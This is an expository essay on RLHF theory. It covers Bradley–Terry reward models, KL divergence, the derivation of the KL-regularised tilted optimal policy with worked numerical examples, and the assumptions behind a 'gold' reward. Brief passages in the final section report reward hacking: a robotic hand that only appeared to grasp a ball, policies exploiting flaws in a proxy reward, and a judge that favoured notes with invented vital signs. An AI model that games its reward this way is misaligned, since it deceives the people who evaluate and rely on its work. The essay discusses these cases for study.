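# Gold reward models and the KL-regularised objective in alignment theory

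## Language models as policies, learned rewards and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers collect comparisons between answers, fit a numerical score to them, and adjust the model so that its answers score higher while it stays fairly close to where it started. Alignment theory often describes this procedure by its ideal endpoint, the model that would maximise a perfect score (the "gold" reward) minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Defining that ideal requires treating a language model as a probability distribution, turning preferences into numbers, and measuring how far one distribution is from another.

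### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses GPT-2, an OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each step yields 50,257 probabilities that add up to one. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a special end marker or reaches a length limit.

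The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and a response y consisting of the tokens y₁ to y_T,

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "Paris" as the first token and 0.5 to the end marker after it. The one-word response "Paris" has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. All other responses, such as "Paris, of course" and "London", share the remaining 0.6.

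The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual RLHF setup, which treats the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action that receives one reward at the end. Each token could also be treated as a separate action.

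Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. It changes the model's parameters, which determine every next-token probability and therefore the probabilities of whole responses. Lambert compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was trained only to continue text, gives George W. Bush, followed by unrelated scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further from Llama 3.1, gives the name and the dates in office and then stops. Either model could in principle produce either text, because these models give every token at least a tiny probability. Fine-tuning made the short answer likely and the one with unrelated text very unlikely.

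### Rewards from pairwise comparisons

Developers need a score to decide which responses to make more likely. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers struggled to give consistent absolute ratings, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as ratings. Labellers therefore typically make pairwise comparisons, picking the better of two responses to the same prompt.

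The standard way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge picks a response with probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of a response is the exponential of its reward r, this becomes

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

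In the formula, the probability that a labeller will choose y depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that the labeller will choose y.

The model thus treats disagreement between labellers, which is common, as noise around a shared reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and reports that the labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. This is the rate at which two labellers agree, whereas the 73% above is the chance that one labeller picks y. Two independent labellers who each have a 73% chance of picking y will agree only about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). If every pair of responses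 had the same reward gap, agreement of 72.6% would imply a gap of roughly 1.6.

A reward model is a network that learns to produce these rewards. Developers usually take a language model, remove the layer that outputs token probabilities, and attach one that outputs a single number, r̃(x, y), for a prompt and a response. For each comparison, with y_w the response that the labeller preferred and y_l the other, training lowers the loss

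−log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r̃(x, y_w) − r̃(x, y_l)))) ].

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the labeller's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, identifies the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. Adding 5 to every score would leave the differences, and therefore the predicted choices, unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own sample answers averaged zero.

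To test how well reward models predict people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labellers in the group left out. The models had evidently learned more than the quirks of individual labellers, although all the labellers had passed the same screening test.

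Before the method was applied to text, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, fitted rewards to human choices between short video clips of an agent's behaviour, also using the Bradley–Terry formula. It added a constant chance of labeller error, because people sometimes choose wrongly even when one option is far better. Under the formula alone, the error rate approaches zero as the difference in reward grows.

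### KL divergence and its two directions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let π_ref be the reference policy, meaning the model as it stood before anyone optimised it for reward. The divergence of a new policy π from it, on a prompt x, is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where the sum runs over all responses. Natural logarithms give the result in units called nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

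Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and fine-tuning moves A to 0.9 and B to 0.1. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

Swapping the two distributions gives a different answer:

KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

KL divergence is asymmetric, so it is not a distance in the mathematical sense. The reverse direction, KL(π‖π_ref), averages over responses from the new policy, while the forward direction, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over responses from the reference policy.

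The choice of direction matters a great deal at the extremes. If fine-tuning eliminates B, so that A has probability 1, the reverse divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats. The forward divergence is infinite, because the reference policy still produces B half the time and the new policy never does. The reverse divergence becomes infinite if the new policy produces a response that the reference policy never would. A penalty on the reverse divergence, which RLHF uses, therefore lets a policy abandon responses with little penalty but heavily penalises it for producing responses that were very improbable under the reference policy. Ordinary supervised training works in the forward direction. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows that raising the probability of a fixed set of example answers amounts to minimising the forward divergence between the distribution of those examples and the model.

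Real prompts have far too many possible responses to sum over, but the reverse divergence is an average under π, so we can estimate it from a sample. We draw responses from π, add up each response's token log-probabilities under both models to get log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), and take the mean. Ziegler and colleagues steered their fine-tuned models to a divergence of 6 nats on one task and 10 on another, for continuations about 24 tokens long. At 10 nats, a typical continuation from the fine-tuned model was e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable under that model as under the original.

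### The pipeline and the origin of its penalty

InstructGPT shows the usual sequence. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such demonstrations. The resulting supervised model serves as the reference policy, so π_ref here is already some way from the raw text predictor. Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from these. Finally, on 31,000 further prompts, a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the supervised model to raise the average of

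r̃(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

over responses drawn from the policy itself. The average of the second term is β times the reverse KL divergence, so the coefficient β sets the price of drift. With β at 0.1, a response that has become e¹⁰ times as probable as before loses one point of reward. Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, though the final recipe also mixed in some ordinary text prediction to protect performance on standard benchmarks.

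The penalty is older than this pipeline, and researchers have given several reasons for it. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, took a network that had learned to write melodies from data and trained it further to follow rules of music theory. No set of rules captures what makes a melody pleasing, so they did not want the rules to overwrite what the network had learned. They borrowed their objective from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the objective to chatbots, with rewards computed from users' reactions, such as the sentiment of replies and the length of the conversation. They split the penalty into two parts. The log π_ref part favours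 realistic responses that the data are likely to cover, and the −log π part keeps the chatbot from repeating a few stock phrases.

Ziegler and colleagues combined the KL penalty with a large pretrained language model and a reward learned from human comparisons. In their story-continuation tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because labellers judged only style and the experimenters relied on the penalty to keep passages coherent and on topic. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model beat the human-written references in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times its size. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to preserve variety and to keep the policy from producing text too unlike what the reward model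 had seen in training.

Most of these reasons stem from distrust of the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, offer one that would apply even if the reward were perfect. Without a penalty, the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the best response to each prompt, or divides it among the best ones if several tie. Korbak and colleagues argue that a language model should keep a spread of responses even when one is the best, partly because the spread reflects the model's uncertainty. They concede that in translation or summarisation there is a case for caring only about the best output.

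Developers in 2026 no longer follow the InstructGPT recipe closely. In addition to human comparisons, they use language models as judges, rubrics for individual prompts, and automatic checkers that test whether a mathematical answer is right or a program runs. Many recipes also omit the KL penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 do without it. Lambert also reports that in TMax, a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version set β to zero. Most theory still analyses the penalised objective.

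The procedure moves the model's distribution over responses towards a target distribution that nobody has written out or can compute. Korbak and colleagues recommend separating the task of specifying the target from the task of finding a model that approximates it. Both tasks are difficult. The learned reward is only a proxy for what people want, and the set of possible responses is very large. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that this set is astronomically large even though fixing a vocabulary and a maximum length makes it finite.

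## The KL-regularised objective and its exact optimum

The idealised objective has the same form as the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, with a gold reward r* in place of the learned reward r̃. For a KL coefficient β greater than zero, the ideal policy maximises

J(π) = E_x [ E_{y∼π(·|x)}[ r*(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ],

where E_x averages over prompts and the inner average runs over responses drawn from π.

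The objective is an average of separate terms, one for each prompt, and the ideal policy can use any probability distribution over responses to each prompt. We can therefore solve the problem for one prompt at a time and leave x out of the notation.

### Deriving the tilted policy

The derivation needs some algebra and one fact about KL divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a version of it that many later papers cite. First, write both terms as a single average under π:

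J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [ r*(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Take out a factor of −β:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r*(y)/β ].

Since r*(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r*(y)/β), the two terms in the bracket combine:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp(r*(y)/β) ] ).

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not add up to one. They add up to the partition function,

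Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r*(y)/β).

Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, the tilted policy:

π_tilted(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r*(y)/β) / Z.

Now replace the denominator with Z · π_tilted(y). The probabilities π(y) add up to one, so log Z comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_tilted).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, because KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The tilted policy is therefore the unique optimum, and the objective's maximum value is β log Z.

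The argument works for any reward, gold or not, as long as Z is finite. Z is finite if responses have a maximum length, because there are then only finitely many responses. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, allows infinitely many responses and assumes instead that the reward has an upper bound. Dymetman also points out that the last line ranks suboptimal policies too. A real network can represent only some distributions, and the best of these is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π_tilted).

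Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π_tilted(y) / π_tilted(y′) = [ π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′) ] × exp( (r*(y) − r*(y′)) / β ).

If one response's reward is higher than another's by β, the optimum thus multiplies its odds relative to the other by e, or about 2.7. The optimum depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so adding an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves it unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. This is convenient because Bradley–Terry comparisons determine only those differences. The scale of the reward does affect the optimum, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

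### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is adequate and common, B is better but less common, and C is bad and rare. Their reference probabilities are 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, and their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The calculation below uses β = 0.5.

| Response | π_ref | r* | exp(r*/β) | π_ref × exp(r*/β) | π_tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.253 |
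| B | 0.28 | 1 | 7.389 | 2.069 | 0.746 |
| C | 0.02 | −1 | 0.135 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The fifth column adds up to Z ≈ 2.77, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. The mean gold reward rises from 0.28 − 0.02 = 0.26 under the reference policy to 0.746 − 0.001 ≈ 0.75 under the tilted policy. The divergence is

KL(π_tilted‖π_ref) = 0.253 log(0.253/0.70) + 0.746 log(0.746/0.28) + 0.001 log(0.001/0.02) ≈ 0.47 nats.

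The optimal policy scores 0.745 − 0.5 × 0.472 ≈ 0.51 on the objective, which matches β log Z = 0.5 × 1.019. The reference policy scores 0.26, which is its mean reward, because its divergence from itself is zero. A policy that always gave the best answer, B, would have a mean reward of 1, but its divergence would be log(1/0.28), or 1.27 nats. It would therefore score only 0.36, less than the optimal policy, which answers B three-quarters of the time.

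### A fixed KL budget, and the limits of β

Instead of penalising drift, we can cap it at ε nats and maximise mean reward under that constraint. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two versions agree. The capped problem is convex and the reference policy's drift is strictly below the cap, so a standard duality theorem shows that the solution is again a tilted policy, with β as the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. In the example, a cap of 0.47 nats gives the same policy as β = 0.5. Any cap above 1.27 nats has no effect, since the policy can already answer B every time.

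With many prompts, the cap can apply to the average divergence or to the divergence on each prompt. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, caps the average, which leads to a single β for all prompts. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) caps the divergence on every prompt. The multiplier can then differ between prompts, so this version matches the penalised objective only if β can vary too.

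The next table shows how the optimum for the three-response example changes with β.

| β | A | B | C | Mean gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.700 | 0.280 | 0.020 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.661 | 0.323 | 0.015 | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.477 | 0.518 | 0.005 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.253 | 0.746 | 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | almost 0 | 1.00 | 1.27 |

As β grows, the exponential factors approach 1 and the optimum approaches the reference policy. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to the responses with the highest reward, which here means B alone. If A and B both had a reward of 1, the limit would keep their original proportions of 0.70 to 0.28, giving them probabilities of about 71% and 29%. As β approaches zero, the divergence approaches a finite value, −log of the probability that the reference policy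 gives to the top-scoring responses.

The value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the reference policy. Dymetman shows this for rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, where the penalised optimum adds 1/β to the reference policy's log-odds of a correct answer. Reaching 90% correct takes a β of 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. If it is right 90% of the time, β must be infinite. Experiments that use the same β with different reference policies therefore have different target success rates.

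### The largest possible gain in reward

Taking logarithms of the tilted policy and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two policies:

r*(y) = β log( π_tilted(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues average this equation twice. Under the tilted policy, the mean reward is β KL(π_tilted‖π_ref) + β log Z. Under the reference policy, it is −β KL(π_ref‖π_tilted) + β log Z. Subtracting the second from the first gives the exact gain:

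gain = β [ KL(π_tilted‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π_tilted) ].

The sum of the reverse and forward KL divergences is called the Jeffreys divergence. In the example, the reverse divergence is 0.472 nats and the forward divergence is 0.499 nats, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.971 ≈ 0.485. Direct calculation gives the same value, 0.745 − 0.260 = 0.485.

This expression is hard to use before training, because it refers to the tilted policy. The second expression of Monteiro Paes and colleagues refers only to the reference policy and the reward:

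gain = Cov_ref( r*, exp(r*/β) / Z ),

where Cov_ref is the covariance over responses drawn from the reference policy. The quantity exp(r*/β)/Z is the factor by which tilting multiplies a response's probability, which is 0.361 for A, 2.666 for B and 0.049 for C. These factors average 1 under the reference policy. The average of reward times factor is 0.745, and subtracting the product of the two averages, 0.26 × 1, again leaves 0.485.

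If all the reference policy's responses to a prompt have the same reward, the covariance is zero and reweighting them does not raise the expected reward. When β is large, the gain is roughly the variance of the reward under the reference policy divided by β. In the example, that variance is 0.232, so at β = 5 the approximation gives 0.046, compared with an exact gain of 0.048.

Before these results, researchers relied on a rule of thumb that the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. Several groups had seen this pattern in experiments, and Mroueh proved a version of it as an upper bound. The proof assumes that the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, which roughly means that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with some variance σ². Every policy π with a finite divergence then satisfies

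E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ √( 2σ² KL(π‖π_ref) ).

The bound follows from the same identity as the tilted policy. No policy scores above β log Z, so for every β the gain is at most

β KL(π‖π_ref) + β log E_ref[ exp( (r − E_ref[r]) / β ) ].

The sub-Gaussian assumption limits the second term to σ²/(2β). Choosing the β that makes the total smallest, σ/√(2KL), gives the square root.

If the reward is exactly normal under the reference policy, the bound is an equality for the tilted policy. Tilting a normal distribution raises its mean by σ²/β and leaves its variance unchanged. The divergence is σ²/(2β²) in each direction, so the exact formula gives β × 2 × σ²/(2β²) = σ²/β, which matches the square-root rule.

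For other distributions the rule can be quite inaccurate. The rewards in the example lie between −1 and 1, which allows σ = 1, so the bound is √(2 × 0.472) ≈ 0.97, twice the true gain of 0.485. Replacing σ² with the ordinary variance of 0.232 gives 0.468, which is closer but falls below the true gain and so is not an upper bound. Mroueh also notes that bounded rewards are unrealistic, since reward models usually end in a layer whose output has no limit. If high rewards are somewhat more common than the sub-Gaussian assumption allows, the bound gains an extra term proportional to the divergence.

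Monteiro Paes and colleagues present their formula as an improvement on the square-root bound because it is exact and makes no assumption about the distribution of rewards. However, the bound applies directly to any policy, while the exact formula describes only the tilted one. Varying β mostly overcomes this limitation, because it gives the highest mean reward that any training algorithm can achieve at each level of divergence, for the same reward and reference policy.

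### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

The tilted policy has the form of Bayes' rule, in which a posterior is proportional to a prior multiplied by a likelihood. Korbak and colleagues interpret the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. On this view, fine-tuning updates a distribution over responses, and the reward determines how much probability each response gains or loses.

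To make the analogy exact, they introduce a yes-or-no event, that a response is "optimal", and set its probability to the exponential of the reward divided by β. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Shifting all the rewards by the same amount doesn't change the tilted policy, so in the example we can subtract 1 from each, giving −1, 0 and −2. At β = 0.5, the three responses are then optimal with probabilities 0.135, 1 and 0.018. If we draw responses from the reference policy and keep each one with its probability of being optimal, we keep about 37.5% of them. Of those, 25.3% are A, 74.6% are B and 0.1% are C, the same proportions as in the tilted policy.

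The event sometimes has a natural meaning. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, the posterior is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. For a general reward, the event is a mathematical device. Nobody observes that a response is optimal, and developers choose β, which sets the strength of the evidence.

The reading does support separating the choice of a target, which Korbak and colleagues call modelling, from its approximation, which they call inference. Exponentiating a reward is only one way to choose a target. If a chatbot must never swear, for instance, the target could give zero probability to every response with a swear word and keep the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Ordinary RLHF approximates the target by training a network to be close to it, which statisticians call variational inference, but one could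 also leave the network unchanged and sample from the target.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) takes the second route for agents built on commercial models whose parameters users cannot change. It targets the same tilted policy by running several attempts at a task in parallel. At intervals, it drops some of the less promising attempts and copies the better ones, guided by a small network that predicts future reward. With enough computation at run time, the method outperformed GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, even though GRPO had access to the parameters.

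Korbak and colleagues also doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that maximising reward without a KL penalty makes language models degenerate, whereas methods that match a target distribution without being equivalent to reinforcement learning work well. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) develops this argument and treats RLHF as a special case of distribution matching. For the penalised objective, the two frameworks are different descriptions of the same problem, because J(π) and −β KL(π‖π_tilted) differ only by a constant. The Bayesian description makes it easier to tell a bad target from a bad approximation. It helps less with practical settings such as β, and Korbak and colleagues concede that it did not explain the square-root pattern in the experiments. The results on normally distributed rewards have since partly explained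 that pattern.

### Whether a gold reward would still need the penalty

Rafailov and colleagues justify the KL penalty by saying that it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the policy's outputs. A gold reward has no errors, so the first reason doesn't apply, but the second still could.

Korbak and colleagues base their argument on the second. Without the penalty, the policy puts all its probability on the best response, which they call distribution collapse. Neither a perfect reward nor perfect exploration would prevent it, because moving probability from a worse response to a better one always raises the average reward. They also cite work on translation, summarisation, story generation and code in which maximising reward made outputs less fluent and less varied. That evidence is weaker than the mathematical argument, because the rewards in those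 experiments were imperfect and may have caused some of the loss of fluency and variety.

One objection to the penalty is that if the reward is gold, B is better than A by definition, yet the penalised optimum in the example still gives A a quarter of the time. Someone who wants one good translation has no use for the worse one, and the penalty lowers their average reward by 0.25 points. Korbak and colleagues reply that a spread of answers reflects the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor, so methods that compare many samples do better.

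Neither reply is decisive when the reward is gold. The output with the highest gold reward cannot be poor, even though an ordinary model's most probable output may well be. Uncertainty is worth keeping if someone will use it, but tilting changes the reference policy's probabilities by an amount that depends on β, so the tilted policy may not be calibrated even if the reference policy was.

A better argument for the penalty is that r* scores one response at a time, while some preferences are about the whole distribution of responses. A person who asks for ten story ideas does not want the same one ten times, and a teacher may not want every pupil to receive the same essay plan. No score for a single response can capture this, because variety in itself never raises the average score. The objective needs a further term that depends on the whole policy. The KL penalty is one candidate, though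 a rough one, since it preserves whatever variety the reference policy had, including its worse answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that outcomes end up appearing in proportion to their rewards. With that change, a KL penalty can serve solely to keep the policy near the reference.

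The penalty is more clearly useful when many responses tie for the highest reward, as when a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that without regularisation, every distribution over correct answers is equally good, including one that always produces the same answer. With any positive β, however small, the tilted policy is the only optimum. It multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor, because they have the same reward, and so keeps their original proportions.

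Models trained on such rewards nevertheless lose variety. Dymetman cites several studies in which training raised the chance that a single attempt was correct but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts was, sometimes below that of the reference policy. Where training included a penalty, the exact optimum cannot explain this loss, so the cause must be the approximation. Dymetman illustrates this with a toy model that writes three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which makes 9 of the 27 sequences correct. The trained policy's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it cannot represent the ideal distribution over all nine. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one. A more flexible policy that could represent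 the ideal distribution also collapsed when β was small, because gradient ascent reached a concentrated solution first. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β largely avoided this.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims a stronger guarantee, that the penalty prevents collapse. It proves that if the reference policy gives every response some probability, the penalised optimum does too. The proof is correct, but the conclusion depends on a weak definition of collapse. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, A and C still have positive probabilities, but the policy answers B 9,999 times out of 10,000. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) uses a more practical definition, based on how many distinct correct strategies a model effectively still uses. By that definition, moving probability from wrong answers to right ones is ordinary learning, and collapse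 occurs only when the variety among the right answers shrinks.

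## What a gold reward is and what it presupposes

The derivation of the tilted policy works for any reward, so it doesn't determine which reward is "gold". Researchers use "gold reward" and its near-synonym "true reward" for four different things, and a statement that holds for one can be false for another.

### Four uses of the term

Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a reward gold if it "perfectly quantifies the preferences of a user", and say that nobody has direct access to such a reward in practice. So in their experiments on summaries and on safe answers to harmful requests, they optimise trained reward models and measure the gains with those same models.

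Theorists who study regret can work with a looser notion of gold reward. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), r* is an unknown function with values between zero and a fixed maximum. An algorithm must find responses that score well on r* using only an imperfect reward model, and its regret is how far its score on r* falls below that of a better policy. The function can represent agreement with human preferences, whether a mathematical argument passes a proof checker, or whether a program passes its tests.

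In experiments, the gold reward is often another model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT to produce them. They always marked the response it scored higher as preferred.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) treats an expert's judgement, such as a physician's review of a drafted clinical note, as the true reward. Such judgements are expensive but obtainable, and the method uses a few of them to correct a cheap automated judge. In the clinical experiment, however, physician review was not available for thousands of notes, so judgements from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra served as a synthetic gold reward instead.

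| What "gold" refers to | Who can observe it | Can it misjudge what the user wants? |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect score for a user's preferences (Monteiro Paes and colleagues) | Nobody | No, by definition |
| An unknown r* in regret theory (Huang and colleagues) | Not the algorithm, though others may | Depends on what r* represents |
| A reward model in place of people (Gao and colleagues) | The experimenters, for any response | Yes |
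| Expert labels (Dandapanthula and colleagues) | Anyone who pays, for a few responses | Yes |

A gold reward can be a user's perfect score, which nobody can observe, or a synthetic score, which experimenters use because they can observe it. Optimising the perfect score cannot lead to reward hacking. But a policy trained directly on a synthetic gold reward such as the InstructGPT reward model could exploit its mistakes, since that model sometimes mispredicted labellers' choices. Collecting more labels from the model would bring a proxy closer to it, but no closer to people than the model itself is. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and note that their setting leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend.

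The meaning of "gold" can shift within a single paper. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest choosing between reward models by comparing each with a gold signal on samples from the reference policy. This comparison requires a signal someone can observe, so the signal cannot be the perfect score they define.

The rest of this section is mostly about the perfect score, because that score would make the tilted policy an ideal of alignment. The score can exist only if people have preferences before anyone asks about them, and if those preferences are complete, stable and measurable on one scale. There must also be either only one person or an agreed way to combine several people's preferences.

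### Preferences that form in the asking

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Someone choosing between two drafts of a condolence letter may have no preference until they have weighed honesty against kindness, and the wording of the question might change how they weigh them. Psychologists have documented many such effects of framing and anchoring. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for random errors in people's choices but not for these systematic effects.

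*Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the point to AI systems, which help form the preferences they are meant to satisfy. A standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish an assistant that respects people's choices from one that changes what they want. For example, an essay that persuades its reader to support a policy they had opposed may deserve a low score by the reader's earlier views and a high score by their later ones, so a gold reward has to specify which views count.

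The same difficulty arises over how much information the judge should have. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. In the clinical experiment of Dandapanthula and colleagues, the automated judge favoured notes that recorded vital signs, and so overrated notes in which these were invented. A physician who saw only the note might make the same mistake, but one who also had the consultation transcript could catch it. Most people would say that the gold reward should follow the better-informed physician. But the judge could be given still more information, from the patient's full records to the outcome a year later, and the definition of a gold reward does not determine where to stop. Each addition also moves r* further from the preferences of any actual user.

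### Complete and stable preferences

Representing a person's preferences with one number per response assumes that, for any two responses, they prefer one or value both equally. Suppose someone can't rank a frank reply against a gentle one. We then correct a date in the frank reply. They prefer the corrected version to the original, but still can't rank it against the gentle reply. If "can't rank" meant equal value, both frank versions would have the same score as the gentle reply, but the corrected version must score higher than the original. No assignment of numbers therefore fits these judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such preferences with ranges of values or partial rankings instead, but the tilted policy requires a number for every response.

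Preferences also change, and one person can hold several at once. A student may want to have a finished translation tonight and to be able to read French by next summer. *Constructive Alignment* describes preferences as layered across time horizons and warns that aligning to a snapshot of them can misrepresent longer-term commitments.

A fixed function r*(x, y) can represent preferences that change over time if the prompt x includes the date and the user's identity and circumstances. However, the policy can use only the features it actually receives, and this approach does not settle whether the user's present or later preferences should take priority.

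### Strength of preference

Ranking responses correctly is not enough to determine the tilted policy. In the earlier three-response example, with rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C, the optimum at β = 0.5 gave B about 75% of the probability. The ranking would be the same if B's reward were 0.2 or 3, but B would get 37% in the first case and 99% in the second.

The rewards must therefore measure how much better one response is than another. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry training does not capture this. The gap in reward it produces reflects how consistently people choose one response over the other. Almost everyone prefers a letter without a spelling mistake, so the corrected letter gets a much higher reward. People disagree about whether a doctor should volunteer a bleak prognosis, so the gap is small, even though people on each side may care far more about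 this than about spelling.

Economists usually define strength of preference through choices between gambles. If a person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and D, then B's value is halfway between the values of A and D. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising the average of some utility function. Such a function suits the objective J(π), which averages rewards over random responses. But the theorem assumes completeness and doesn't fix the unit of measurement. For a single prompt, β can absorb the unit. With one β for all prompts, a point of reward has to mean the same thing for a poem as for a medical question.

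### Disagreement between people

Korbak and colleagues collected four figures on how often people agreed in early RLHF projects, from work published in 2020 and 2022. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time. In the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with one another 68% of the time and with researchers 77% of the time. In a project at Anthropic, labellers and researchers agreed only 63% of the time.

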